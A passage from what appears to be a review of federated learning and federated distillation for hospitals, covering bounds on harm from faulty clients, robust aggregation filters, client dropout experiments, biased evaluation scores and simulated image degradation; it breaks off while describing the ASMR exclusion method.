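| Method | Similar data, no faults | Similar data, ten faulty | Very different data, no faults | Very different data, ten faulty |
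|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5.2 | 90.0 | 9.1 | 90.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median of weights | 5.3 | 5.4 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
| FedDF | 5.4 | 90.1 | 9.2 | 89.7 |
| FedRAD | 5.3 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 12.6 |

With ten digits, an error of 90% is no better than guessing. A version of FedDF that used median scores but still averaged the weights had an error of 81.0% when clients had similar data, so the faulty weights were enough to ruin the model. FedRAD outperforms the median of weights only when clients have very different data. That case is more relevant to hospitals, but results on digits may not carry over to scans.

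### Why a wrong prediction does limited harm

The guarantee of Roux and colleagues covers methods in which clients influence the server only through probabilities. Let $\alpha$ be the share of faulty clients. For one proxy image, let $\bar Y_{\mathcal H}$ be the honest clients' average prediction and $\bar Y_{\mathcal B}$ the faulty clients' average. The server trains on

$$\bar Y = (1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_{\mathcal H} + \alpha\,\bar Y_{\mathcal B}$$

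which differs from the honest average by $\alpha(\bar Y_{\mathcal B} - \bar Y_{\mathcal H})$. Two predictions are furthest apart when each puts all its probability on a different diagnosis, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). The distance between these is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt 2$, so the faulty clients can move the server's target by at most $\sqrt 2\,\alpha$.

For the usual loss functions, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the model's prediction and its target. A shift in the target therefore changes the gradient by at most the size of the shift times some factor $C$:

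$$\big\|\nabla_w \mathcal L(w, \bar Y_{\mathcal H}) - \nabla_w \mathcal L(w, \bar Y)\big\| \;\le\; C\alpha\,\big\|\bar Y_{\mathcal H} - \bar Y_{\mathcal B}\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt 2\, C\alpha$$

$C$ depends on the server's model and the proxy images, but not on anything the clients send. Roux and colleagues prove that if the error is also smooth, training reduces the squared gradient for the honest target to the order of $1/T + \alpha^2C^2$ after $T$ steps. The second term does not shrink as $T$ grows.

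The theorem needs no separate assumption about how much hospitals differ, because predictions from honest hospitals are never more than $\sqrt 2$ apart. Robust rules for weights need such an assumption because weights from honest hospitals can be any distance apart. Peng and colleagues' result on wrong labels is similar to the theorem in that a faulty client can shift the average only by a limited amount.

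The guarantee has three limitations. In a simple linear classifier, $C$ for one image is at most the length of its vector of pixel values, but in a deep network it changes with the weights and can become large. Roux and colleagues do not estimate $C$, so the bound cannot be used to calculate how much accuracy is lost. The guarantee is also relative to the honest hospitals' average prediction, which may be wrong. Finally, the theorem covers only the server's training on one set of predictions. In the next round, the honest hospitals start from a model that the faulty ones have already influenced, so their predictions may be less accurate.

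### Bounded harm can still reverse a diagnosis

Suppose the honest hospitals' average prediction for a proxy image is 0.8 for cancer and 0.2 for no cancer, and every faulty hospital sends 0 for cancer and 1 for no cancer. With 10% of hospitals faulty, the server's target for cancer falls to 0.72, so cancer is still the more likely class. With 45% faulty, it falls to 0.44, and the server trains its model to classify the image as healthy. Both shifts are within the theorem's limit.

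The majority diagnosis flips when $(1-\alpha)$ times the honest probability falls below one half:

| Faulty hospitals | Target when the honest average is (0.8, 0.2) | Honest probability below which the diagnosis can flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | (0.72, 0.28) | 0.56 |
| 1 in 5 | (0.64, 0.36) | 0.63 |
| 1 in 3 | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.75 |
| 9 in 20 | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.91 |

In a federation of five hospitals, one faulty hospital can therefore reverse the combined prediction in any case where the other four hospitals' models have less than 63% confidence. These are the difficult cases, where clinicians would most want help.

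Softening predictions by raising the temperature makes it easier for faulty hospitals to reverse the combined prediction. If every honest hospital predicts (0.8, 0.2) at a temperature of 1, the same scores give (0.67, 0.33) at a temperature of 2. A faulty hospital may ignore the temperature and still send (0, 1). The combined prediction then flips when more than 25% of hospitals are faulty, compared with more than 37.5% without softening. Freire and colleagues describe temperature scaling as one of the field's standard protections against unreliable teachers, but it restrains an honest but overconfident hospital only if that hospital applies it.

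### Tests with nine faulty clients out of twenty

Roux and colleagues tested the method on photographs of everyday objects, animals and clothing. They divided each dataset evenly and at random among 20 clients, nine of them faulty, and trained for ten rounds. On CINIC-10, accuracy was 80.2% when all clients were honest.

In the mildest test, where all nine faulty clients sent the same randomly chosen label for each image, accuracy fell only to 76.9%. Random errors on different images pull the model in different directions and probably mostly cancel out. FedAvg, by contrast, collapsed when just two of the 20 clients sent random noise in place of their weights.

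The two stronger tests were attacks in which the faulty clients could see the honest clients' predictions and coordinated their wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on CINIC-10 for three ways of combining predictions.

| Faulty clients' behaviour | Plain averaging | Geometric median | Filter by Roux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Weaker coordinated attack | 54.6 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
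| Stronger coordinated attack | 45.9 | 71.2 | 79.2 |

Nine broken computers are unlikely to produce coordinated errors, so the first row is closer to most accidental faults. But some accidents are systematic. If several hospitals use the same software and it maps a diagnosis code to the wrong one, their errors will be in the same direction and will not cancel out.

The server runs the filter, called ExpGuard, in every round. It gives each client an outlier score based on all the client's predictions, and multiplies the client's weight by $\exp(-\text{score})$. The weights carry over to later rounds, so a client that is repeatedly an outlier soon has almost no influence. The calculation took at most 3.2 seconds per round, because predictions contain far fewer numbers than a model.

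The filter works less well against an attack designed to avoid it. When the faulty clients chose wrong answers that resembled honest ones, accuracy with the filter fell to about 73%, slightly lower than with plain averaging. On the 100-category dataset, one of the undisguised attacks reduced accuracy from 66.8% to 57.2% despite the filter.

For hospitals, the main limitation of the tests is that every client's data came from the same distribution. Roux and colleagues did this deliberately, because differences between clients' data cause serious problems even when every client is honest. The tests therefore could not reveal whether a hospital with unusual patients would lose influence unfairly. In a real federation, such a hospital could have a higher outlier score in every round. If its score is 0.2 above the other hospitals' scores each time, its relative weight after ten rounds is $e^{-2}$,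 or 14%, of what it should be.

Some robust rules do not work on predictions. Roux and colleagues give an example with three clients that predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each position is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 0.9 and so is not a valid set of probabilities. The geometric median avoids this problem, but like the filter, it needs each client's individual predictions, which secure aggregation would hide.

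### When a hospital drops out

A hospital that drops out can change the server's training target as much as one that sends a faulty prediction. Suppose three hospitals estimate the probability of a rare cancer in a proxy image as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first has treated many patients with that cancer. The average is 0.4, but it falls to 0.15 if the first hospital drops out. The server then trains its model to predict a low probability for the cancer.

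Losing a hospital affects the shared model immediately. In FedAvg, by contrast, the shared weights retain a hospital's earlier contributions, which fade over several rounds. Roux and colleagues restart the server's model from scratch in every round because inaccurate early predictions otherwise did lasting damage. Any influence from the missing hospital then remains only in the other hospitals' models, which started the round from the previous shared model.

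Giving extra weight to rarely available hospitals works less well for predictions than for gradients. If the first hospital is present in one round out of three, its predictions should count three times in that round. The target would then be 1.00 for cancer and 0.67 for no cancer, which add up to more than 1, so they are rescaled to 0.60 and 0.40. In the other two rounds, the rescaled cancer probability is 0.15, so the average over all three rounds is 0.30 instead of 0.40.

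Sharpening, a common step when clients have different data, makes the loss worse. In *Soft-Label Caching and Sharpening for Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation*, Azuma, Nishio and colleagues (2025) raise each averaged probability to a power and rescale the results to add up to 1, which makes vague averages more decisive. With a power of 1.5, which they used for clients with very different data, the cancer probability of 0.40 becomes 0.35, and the 0.15 left after the dropout becomes 0.07. Sharpening improved overall accuracy in their tests, but it always favours the majority's answer, even when the minority is right.

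The server could instead store each hospital's latest predictions and reuse them while that hospital is absent, much as MIFA reuses gradients. The average in the example would then stay at 0.4. Old predictions are also less dangerous than old gradients, which can move the model all the way to the value that is best for a hospital that has left. A stored prediction of 0.9 would still count for one third of the average, and its influence would not grow. However, the server must keep using the same proxy images, and the stored predictions don't include anything the hospital would have learned since.

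Azuma and colleagues tested a related kind of storage with 100 clients and photographs in ten categories. To reduce communication, their server reused old predictions for a set number of rounds. The results suggest that predictions stay useful for many rounds. Reusing them for up to 200 rounds lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but with 400 or more, training failed to reach the target accuracy within 3,000 rounds.

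But their server stored only the averages, so the result does not show that storage protects against dropout. If the cancer hospital goes offline after the server computes an average, the server still has the value of 0.4. But if the hospital is offline during the computation, the server uses 0.15 until the stored value expires, even if the hospital returns the next day. Returning clients receive the averages they missed, which updates their own copies but does not add their predictions to those averages. *FedCache 2.0* (2024) describes a server that stores a separate set of artificial training examples for each client, which could remain in use while that client is offline.

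*Semi-Supervised Federated Learning via Dual Contrastive Learning and Soft Labeling* (2025) tests the effect of missing clients, using data from faulty machines. Its clients share prototypes, which summarise the typical features of each class, instead of predictions. Accuracy was 96.71% with all clients, 96.09% with one client's prototypes missing and 93.57% with three missing. The server updates its prototypes gradually, which reduces the effect of a temporary absence. Accuracy would probably fall further if a missing client were the only one with examples of some class.

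A hospital that has never treated the rare cancer should perhaps not vote on it. *FedCC* (2026) adds an "unknown" class to the shared predictions, so that clients don't have to guess among the known classes. If the cancer specialists were offline and the two inexperienced hospitals each assigned 0.8 to "unknown", the average for that class would also be 0.8. The server could then leave the image out until the specialists return.

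Late predictions have received less attention. *Reviving Stale Updates* (2025) describes distillation in asynchronous federated learning as largely unexplored.

### Medical studies

Medical papers use the term "federated distillation" for methods that work very differently. *Federated Distillation for Medical Image Classification* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes FedMIC, in which each hospital trains a teacher and a student model on its own images. The hospital keeps the teacher and sends the student's compressed weights to the server. Ren and colleagues tested the method on four public medical image datasets. The bound on faulty predictions does not apply to FedMIC, because a faulty hospital can still send weights of any size.

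*Benchmarking Federated Learning & Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (Aiersilan, 2026) shows how distillation can hide a failure in federated training. The study's medical task was to sort three-dimensional head shapes into a healthy group and three forms of craniosynostosis, a condition in which the joints between a baby's skull bones close too early. Five clients first trained a shared teacher model by exchanging weights. A smaller student model then learned from this teacher on the complete training set, gathered in one place.

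Aiersilan compared 13 ways of training the teacher and ten distillation losses. Six of the losses used the correct diagnoses, as the first term of the loss given earlier does. The other four used only the teacher's outputs and internal features. The table shows the students' accuracy with the best teacher and with a failed teacher that did no better than guessing among the four groups.

| Distillation loss | Failed teacher (25.0% accurate) | Best teacher (75.8% accurate) |
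|---|---|---|
| Six losses with correct diagnoses | 93.8–100% | 96.7–100% |
| Four losses without them | 25.0–27.5% | 81.7–84.2% |

When the student was given the correct diagnoses, it learned the task directly and hardly needed the teacher, so its accuracy alone does not show that the federation worked. A dropout test could mislead in the same way, because the student might do well by learning from the labelled data even after every hospital had failed.

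A hospital federation that has a large public dataset with reliable diagnoses should use it as the proxy dataset, including its labels. But this student trained on the same labelled data that the clients were supposed to keep private, which a real server would not have. Aiersilan recommends testing with an unlabelled proxy dataset or without the label term, so that the student's accuracy depends on the federated model.

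This study clearly shows the effect of labels but gives less evidence about how the method would perform in hospitals. The head shapes were generated by a statistical model built from patient data, not taken from individual scans, and there were only 320 for training and 80 for testing. Each client also held a narrow range of diagnoses, a deliberately extreme division that made the federated teachers perform badly.

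### Failures that the studies rarely test

Of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed, 14 concerned healthcare. Most of the 51 discussed robustness, usually to differences between clients' data. Only four named noisy clients as a threat. Eight dealt explicitly with proxy data unlike the clients' own, though only two named this as a threat. The studies outside those eight assumed that the proxy dataset covered every client's data. Three studies dealt with malicious clients, some only partly.

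None of the 51 reviewed studies measured an attack's success both with and without a defence. Roux and colleagues did make this comparison, so the gap does not extend to the whole field. The review covered papers on proxy data up to the end of 2025 and excluded most preprints.

The studies had a median of ten clients, about as many as a hospital federation might have, but their data usually did not resemble data from such a federation. Only three tested differences in the appearance of images or other inputs, such as those between hospitals with different scanners. The results are also hard to check because, although 11 studies released their code, none released its complete artificial proxy dataset. Without the same proxy images, another team that gets a different result cannot tell whether it comes from the method or from the images on which the clients made their predictions.

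## Experiments that remove or delay participants

The proofs suggest that the harm from a missing client depends on how its data differ from the other clients' data and on when it is absent. Stricker and colleagues tested both factors in federations of four to eight clients. They used no medical data, but their federations were about as small as those in medical benchmarks.

### One client, present for two rounds

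The clients trained a shared model with FedAvg for 30 rounds. Depending on the run, one client took part only in the first two rounds, two rounds in the middle, the last two, or both the first two and the last two. Stricker and colleagues compared each run with one in which no client failed.

The experiments used two datasets each of photographs (in 10 or 100 categories), tables (census and forest records), and power output from solar plants. The photographs and tables were divided among the clients either randomly, with different degrees of unevenness, or so that clients shared some classes but also had classes that no other client had. Classification was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. The score was averaged over classes so that rare classes counted as much as common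 ones.

On photographs, the score rose sharply whenever the client took part. The final model improved when the client returned for the last two rounds, and improved further when the client had also taken part at the start, but neither run matched the one without failures. When the client took part in the middle of training, the model lost most of the gain within a few rounds of the client leaving.

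The same order appears in the earlier example, where hospitals A and B have best values of 0 and 10 and the best shared value is 5. Suppose $x$ starts at 0, A is always present and the learning rate is 0.1. Each round with both hospitals changes $x$ to $0.9x + 0.5$, and each round with only A changes it to $0.9x$.

| Rounds in which B takes part | Final value of $x$ |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 4.79 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 |
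| 14 and 15 | 0.20 |
| 29 and 30 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2, 29 and 30 | 1.00 |

Participant B's influence shrinks by a tenth in every round it misses, so its most recent rounds count most. A hospital that has been offline for weeks should therefore rejoin even if only a few rounds of training remain.

There were exceptions. On the census data, which has only two classes, a late return made the model worse in one of the uneven divisions. The returning client had more data than any other, mostly from one class, while the other three together had more of the second class. Stricker and colleagues think its sudden return disrupted the model. When a client was the only one with data from a class, the timing hardly mattered, perhaps because two rounds are too few to learn a class that is missing from the other clients' data. Timing also made little difference in one division of the forest data.

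The type of network mattered less than the data. A larger image network fluctuated more during training but responded to timing in the same way. For solar forecasts, a network with memory for long sequences was steadier than one without it.

Stricker and colleagues present these losses as curves, so the study shows which conditions make a failure worse but gives no typical loss that a hospital could plan for.

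### Scores that rise when a client fails

In most federations, each client tests the shared model on some of its own data and the server combines the results. A client that is offline during training is usually offline for these tests too. The model then gets worse at recognising that client's cases, but the combined results do not show this because they leave those cases out.

Suppose hospital A has half of all test patients and is the only one that treats children, while B and C together have the other half. The accuracies below are invented to show the effect.

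| | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B and C | True average | Average the server reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes part | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| A is offline | 60% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The model's actual score has fallen by ten percentage points, but the server reports a gain of five. If the server keeps the model with the best reported score, it will keep the one that fails on children.

Stricker and colleagues found this bias in photographs, tables and time series. It was larger when classes were more unevenly divided, and unequal amounts of data mattered less. On one of the solar datasets, the gap between the two scores seemed to widen as training went on.

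*Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, an earlier study by the same group (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2025), gives the number of photographs of each class at each client. In a federation of four clients, the one that failed had 41% of all photographs but 81% of those showing deer. Without it, the share of deer in the data fell from 15% to 5%. This change affects the F1 score even though the score gives every class equal weight. When the model mistakes a deer for a horse, the error also counts as a false positive for horses, so removing deer photographs from the test raises the score for horses as well.

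The size of the test set matters much less than its composition. With 100 categories, losing the same client reduced the test set from 4,311 photographs to 1,850, but the score barely changed. Every category still had at least three test photographs, and the client's data was not very different from the rest. When the researchers divided the categories more unevenly, the score became too optimistic here as well.

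A hospital federation could record which sites contributed to each score and compare only scores from the same sites. This would prevent a false gain caused by the change in the test set, but it would not show that the model has become worse for A's patients. In the example, B and C do improve from 85% to 90%. To detect the decline at A, the federation has to test the model there before A uses it, or keep a shared test set that includes patients similar to A's.

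### The missing client's own results

A hospital that drops out may still want to use the finished model. In the 2026 study, Stricker and colleagues found that the model performed much worse for the missing client than if that client had taken part. Adding clients with similar data reduced this gap, but adding clients with new classes of their own could widen it.

For example, if hospital B leaves, the model settles at hospital A's best value of 0, and B's error is 50. If a third hospital with a best value of 9 then joins A, the model settles at 4.5 and B's error falls to 15.1. If the new hospital's best value is −10 instead, the model settles at −5 and B's error rises to 112.5.

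The 2025 study shows that adding clients to a federation can widen or narrow the gap in model performance between a missing client and the others. In tests with 100 categories of photographs, the model was almost as good for the missing client as for the others when the federation had four clients. The gap was largest with eight clients and narrowed again with ten. Stricker and colleagues found that the clients added to reach eight had made the mix of categories more uneven, and the last two balanced it again. A hospital therefore can't rely on a federation's size to protect it during an outage and needs to know whether another member treats similar patients.

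Both studies also tested whether the server can predict which client's failure would do the most harm. They used Shapley values, which measure how much each client improves the model, averaged over different groups of other clients. In the 2025 study, losing the client with the highest value did the most immediate damage, but the values did not reliably rank the others. In the 2026 study, the model scored best without the client that had the lowest values, whose data was very different from the other clients' data.

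A hospital with a low contribution value may still be needed. The server calculates these values on its own test set, which most hospital federations do not have. If that set contains few patients like those at an unusual hospital, the hospital will seem to contribute little or even to harm the model.

### Lung nodules on CT scans

Reported losses are much smaller in medical simulations. In *Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification*, Sufyan, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline lung nodules and judge whether they were malignant. To test the effects of missing and late clients, they divided 888 chest CT scans among eight simulated clients. The standard setup selected half the clients in each round.

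| Condition | Dice score | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setup | 0.927 | 100 |
| 10% of clients drop out at random | 0.921 | 112 |
| 20% drop out at random | 0.913 | 127 |
| 30% of clients available per round | 0.918 | 125 |
| 20% available per round | 0.911 | 142 |
| Results up to three rounds late | 0.919 | 118 |
| Results up to five rounds late | 0.912 | 131 |
| Fast and slow hardware | 0.914 | not given |
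| 30% available, up to three rounds late, mixed hardware and 10% dropout | 0.904 | 148 |

Combining all four problems reduced the Dice score by only 0.023. The area under the curve for malignancy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.951 to 0.932. The combined test also needed 48% more rounds.

The smallest drops in score may be due to chance. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeats training with a different fifth of the data held out each time, gave a 95% confidence interval of ±0.011 around the standard score. The drops with 10% dropout, 30% availability and results up to three rounds late are smaller than 0.011. Sufyan and colleagues give no intervals for the tests with failures.

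The data in the failure tests were probably also divided almost evenly between clients. Sufyan and colleagues describe their main experiments as moderately uneven, but their separate tests of unevenness give a Dice score of 0.921 for that division. The baseline for the failure tests (a score of 0.927, 100 rounds and a spread of 0.008 between clients) exactly matches their results for nearly even data. With very uneven data and no added failures, the score was 0.891, so uneven data lowered the score more than all the failures together. They did not report results for very uneven data combined with failures.

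Other settings are hard to reconcile. The standard configuration lists a 10% dropout rate, which is also one of the failure conditions. It also requires at least four clients per round, but 30% of eight clients is only two or three.

The server multiplied each late update by 0.9 for every round of delay, so an update three rounds late counted 73% as much as one that arrived on time. In the earlier example, a similar discount moved the model further from the slow hospital's best value. The lung study does not show whether this happens with scans. In its hardware test, two of the eight clients had the slowest processors, but Sufyan and colleagues report only the average score for that test and do not link slow hardware to unusual patients.

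In the combined test, the spread between clients grew from 0.008 to 0.034, so some sites lost more than the average. Averaging over nodules can also hide losses. Without added failures, the Dice score was 0.958 for nodules over 10 mm but 0.782 for those under 3 mm, and there are no separate failure-test results for the two groups.

### Emergency buttons and brain tumours

*Severity-aware hierarchical federated learning for privacy-preserving indoor emergency recognition* (Karthik, Venkatraman and Hemalatha, 2026) studied a wearable Bluetooth button that patients press to call for help. Receivers in different zones pick up the signal, and a model classifies each record as an alarm or normal activity. The researchers collected 4,000 records with real hardware and divided them among nine simulated clients, three in each zone. They then simulated clients dropping out or updates being lost in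 transit, and measured the share of alarms the model recognised.

| Failure rate | Alarms recognised, clients drop out | Alarms recognised, updates lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 30% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

These are averages over five folds, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, so most of the differences are within the noise.

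The task explains much of this stability. Karthik and colleagues found that their system had logged a sequence number for every alarm but for no normal records. A centrally trained model that received the sequence number and location, but not the signal strength, recognised 93.7% of alarms. With signal strength and location but no sequence number, user or time, it recognised 1.5%. Any client with a few records of each kind could therefore learn the task almost completely, so losing the other clients would make little difference.

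The main setup also redistributed the records among clients in every round. If the nine-client test did the same, no client kept a fixed set of records, and those missing in one round could reappear at another client in the next. In practice, a hospital's records would not move to another hospital when its server crashed.

Karthik and colleagues also tested the hardware for five minutes with one button and three receivers. The system lost 54% of the packets, and the average gap between those that arrived was 8.3 seconds. The test did not involve federated training, since the packets carried alarm signals rather than model updates, but it shows that a wireless link in a medical device can lose more than the 30% in the simulation.

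Al-Saleh, Tejani and colleagues (2025) report in *A federated learning-based privacy-preserving image processing framework for brain tumor detection* that 10% client dropout reduced accuracy on CT scans from 98.32% to 97.40%. Their "resilience score" also fell, from 0.98 to 0.93. A footnote describes the score as a normalised measure that accounts for lost accuracy and for recovery. It cannot be just the share of accuracy retained, which would be 0.99. The paper gives no formula, so readers cannot calculate the score for another system or judge whether 0.93 is good.

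The results for this test don't include the number of clients. The study uses five elsewhere, and 10% of five is half a client, so the 10% may be a probability per round. If this test used the same five, it was an easy case, because each of the three tumour types was present at three or more clients and no single failure could have removed a type from training.

The figures for the centrally trained reference model are also inconsistent. Al-Saleh and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.07% and an F1 score of 99.55%. Their main results repeat both figures alongside a precision of 98.54% and a sensitivity of 99.82%, which would give an F1 score of 99.18%. The gap between the two F1 scores is almost half the accuracy loss attributed to dropout.

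### Why random dropout does little damage

In most of these tests, each client fails independently, with the same probability in every round. At a 10% dropout rate, a hospital misses about ten scattered rounds out of 100, and the chance that it misses any particular five rounds in a row is 1 in 100,000. Its data are therefore used again before their effect on the model has faded. Even in the lung study's test with 20% availability, each client took part in about 28 of the 142 rounds.

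Equal failure rates also avoid the bias that uneven availability causes. If hospitals A and B each miss 10% of rounds at random, $x$ usually stays between 4.5 and 5.5. If B instead misses only the last ten of 100 rounds, which is about the same number, $x$ falls to 1.74, as in the earlier example of a permanent departure, and B's error rises from 12.5 to 34.1.

When data are evenly divided among hospitals, even a long outage at one of them may do little harm. The model would have fewer examples to learn from, but the remaining hospitals would still have examples of every kind.

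If performance falls only slightly when participants drop out at random, training can cope with brief interruptions. That is little evidence that it can cope when a hospital goes offline for a month or leaves the federation, particularly if that hospital's patients are unusual.

### Designs that would test longer outages

A more realistic simulation would make outages last longer. If an online hospital has a 1% chance of failing in each round and an offline one has a 9% chance of returning, each hospital will be absent 10% of the time, as with ordinary 10% dropout, but its average outage will last 11 rounds instead of 1.1. Comparing the two patterns on the same data would show how much harm comes from the length of outages.

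Simulations should also make hospitals fail together. In the earlier example of ten hospitals with independent 10% failure rates, four or more were offline in only 1.3% of rounds. If four of them share a cloud service that is down 10% of the time, at least four are offline in at least 10% of rounds. Stricker and colleagues removed only one client at a time, and expect simultaneous failures to do more harm. Karthik and colleagues' simulation could test this by switching off all three clients in a given zone together, which happens in only 2.7% of rounds when each client drops out independently 30% of the time.

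To test permanent loss, researchers can remove each site in turn, at different points in training, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Six hospitals, three departure times and five seeds make 90 runs, which is feasible for a small model. Researchers should test the final model from each run at every site, including the one that left. To test delays, they should keep the same site slow throughout the simulation, then repeat the test with a slow site whose patients are unusual.

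Experiments should use data from real sites where possible. Montalvo, Requena and colleagues (2025) included client dropouts in their experiments for *Federated learning for the pathogenicity annotation of genetic variants*. They grouped genetic variants by the institution that had submitted them to a public database. For single-letter changes in genes, six institutions had between 1,417 and 30,815 variants each. They balanced harmful and harmless variants at every institution, which removed one of the differences that real sites would have.

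In the study by Montalvo and colleagues, one of eight institutions had about 90% of the data, and each of the others had 1% or 2%. They left the largest institution out of the federation to avoid bias and used a model trained on its data alone for comparison. A dropout test that removed one of the eight at random would usually remove very little data, and an average over many runs would obscure the one case in eight where most of the data was lost.

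### Rebuilding a lost client's data

*Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (Stępka, Gisolfi and colleagues, 2025) tested the permanent loss of one client in a federation of three. The clients exchanged models directly, without a server, and one of them left after round 5 of up to 200. The models were simple classifiers for wines, iris flowers and handwritten digits. In some runs the clients had similar data, and in others each had a different cluster of examples or different classes.

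The remaining clients could keep the lost client's last model unchanged or remove it. On the wine and iris data, these two responses gave the same accuracy. The researchers also tried replacing the client with a "virtual client" that trained on artificial data, generated either at random or by one of two reconstruction methods.

Model inversion works backwards from the lost client's last model:

1. The remaining clients freeze the weights of that model.
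2. They create random inputs and give them random labels.
3. They adjust the inputs, not the weights, until the model's error on them is low and its gradient is close to zero.
4. The virtual client trains on these inputs in later rounds.

The method relies on the fact that training stops changing a model once the gradient on its data is close to zero. Other inputs that give a near-zero gradient may therefore have a similar effect on training, even if they don't look like the original data. Gradient inversion instead searches for inputs that would have produced the client's last update. This is harder when the update combines many training steps, as it usually does in federated learning.

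The table shows average accuracy over ten folds.

| Data and division | No client lost | Lost client ignored or removed | Random data | Gradient inversion | Model inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, similar data | 97% | 96% | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Wine, different clusters | 99% | 62% | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| Wine, different classes | 97% | 55% | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Iris, similar data | 97% | 90% | 89% | 92% | 95% |
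| Iris, different clusters | 94% | 64% | 70% | 79% | 87% |
| Iris, different classes | 84% | 57% | 57% | 62% | 73% |

On the wine data, the same client loss lowered accuracy by one percentage point when the clients had similar data and by 37 to 42 points when they did not. Tests on evenly divided data cannot detect this effect. Model inversion recovered between 59% and 77% of the lost accuracy in the four uneven cases. The results varied considerably between folds, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points for model inversion in those cases.

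These datasets are far simpler than medical scans, and a deep network has many more weights for the inputs to match. The experiments therefore show that reconstruction can work in principle, but not that it would work in a hospital federation.

If reconstruction did work with scans, it would create a privacy problem. Both methods began as attacks for extracting training data from models. A hospital joins a federation because its records are supposed to stay on its own computers, but after it leaves, the other members use its last model to imitate those records without needing its help or permission. If the hospital left because its patients or ethics committee had withdrawn consent, the virtual client could keep some of the information in use.

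Stępka and colleagues found that the artificial data could be useful without reproducing the originals precisely, so the accuracy gained from a virtual client does not measure how much private information leaks or prove that anyone could identify a patient. To measure the risk, researchers would have to check whether any reconstructed records match real ones too closely.

Protections against such attacks also interfere with the repair. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so it cannot invert them. Differential privacy adds random noise to updates, which makes any reconstruction less accurate. To prepare for its absence, a hospital could instead create artificial examples while it is still a member, check them for privacy, and agree on how long the others may use them. The server could then store these examples, as in FedCache 2.0.

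## Experiments with degraded images

A client with a failing camera can still take part in every round, so tests of missing and late clients do not cover this fault. To study such faults, researchers usually degrade some clients' training images and compare the resulting model with one trained on clean images. The results depend on how closely the artificial damage resembles real damage.

### How medical images degrade

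A CT scanner counts the X-ray photons that pass through the body, and the counts vary by chance. If the average count is 10,000, a measurement is typically off by about 100, or 1%, but if the average is 100, it is off by about 10, or 10%. Low-dose scans use fewer photons, so they are grainier. The computer reconstructs each slice from measurements at many angles, so metal implants cause streaks across the slice and a badly calibrated detector element can leave a ring.

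An MRI scanner collects radio signals over several minutes, and each measurement carries information about the whole image, so if the patient moves, faint copies of the moving part may appear elsewhere in the image. The electronics and the patient's body also add random noise. Most MRI images show the strength of the signal, which cannot be negative, so this noise brightens dark areas instead of averaging to zero.

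*FedAgain* (Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues, 2026) describes what degrades images in ureteroscopy, in which a urologist examines kidney stones through a thin endoscope. Wet tissue reflects light, the camera and the organ move, and blood or stone dust blocks the view. Colours also differ between hospitals' equipment. On pathology slides, much of the damage is physical. Technicians fix, cut, stain and scan the tissue, and each step can leave folds, uneven colour or areas out of focus.

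### Why Gaussian noise is a poor substitute

The simplest way to imitate a bad image is to add Gaussian noise, an independent random number drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel. This resembles the electronic noise of a sensor but lacks the structure of a streak, a reflection or a fold. It also leaves edges in place, so a network can recover much of the image by combining neighbouring pixels, whereas blur removes fine detail.

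In *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025), Rubak, Naveed and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the dental X-rays of one client in five. The noise had a standard deviation of 25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Condition | Median Dice score |
|---|---|
| All clients clean | 0.9489 |
| One client noisy | 0.9485 |
| Noisy client excluded | 0.9479 |

Neither change from the first row was statistically significant. The average distance between predicted and correct outlines fell slightly with the noise, from 1.33 to 1.31 pixels. Rubak and colleagues suspect that the noise helped the model generalise, as it does in data augmentation, where engineers alter training images so that a model learns to ignore irrelevant variation.

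Gaussian noise is also unusually easy to detect. The model in *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders* distinguished noisy endoscope images from clean ones with 97% to 100% accuracy. For motion blur, defocus and lost resolution, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. A blurred image has little fine detail, so the model can probably reconstruct it well and does not flag it.

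Some image collections include more varied simulated damage. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses MediMeta-C, which applies seven general kinds of damage, including blur, pixelation and changes in contrast, at five severity levels. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) simulates damage specific to each of nine types of medical imaging.

Even realistic simulations usually degrade randomly chosen images. In a hospital, the sickest patients may find it hardest to lie still, so blur and disease may occur together. A model could then learn to treat blur as a sign of disease, an error that random degradation would not produce.

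### Excluding clients by the direction of their weights

ASMR, the method of Konstantin and colleagues, excludes clients whose weights point in a different direction from the others'. In each round, the server takes four steps:

1. It scales every client's weights to length one and computes the cosine distance between each pair of clients. This distance is 0 if the weights point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.
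2. It calculates each client's density, $rd(p)$, which is 1 divided by the client's average distance to all the others.
3. It calculates each client's outlier factor, $OF(p)$, the average of the other clients' densities divided by the client's own:

$$OF(p) = \frac{1}{|N(p)|}\sum_{o \in N(p)} \frac{rd(o)}{rd(p)}$$

4. It sorts the clients by outlier factor, finds the largest gap between neighbours in the list, and excludes everyone above the gap.

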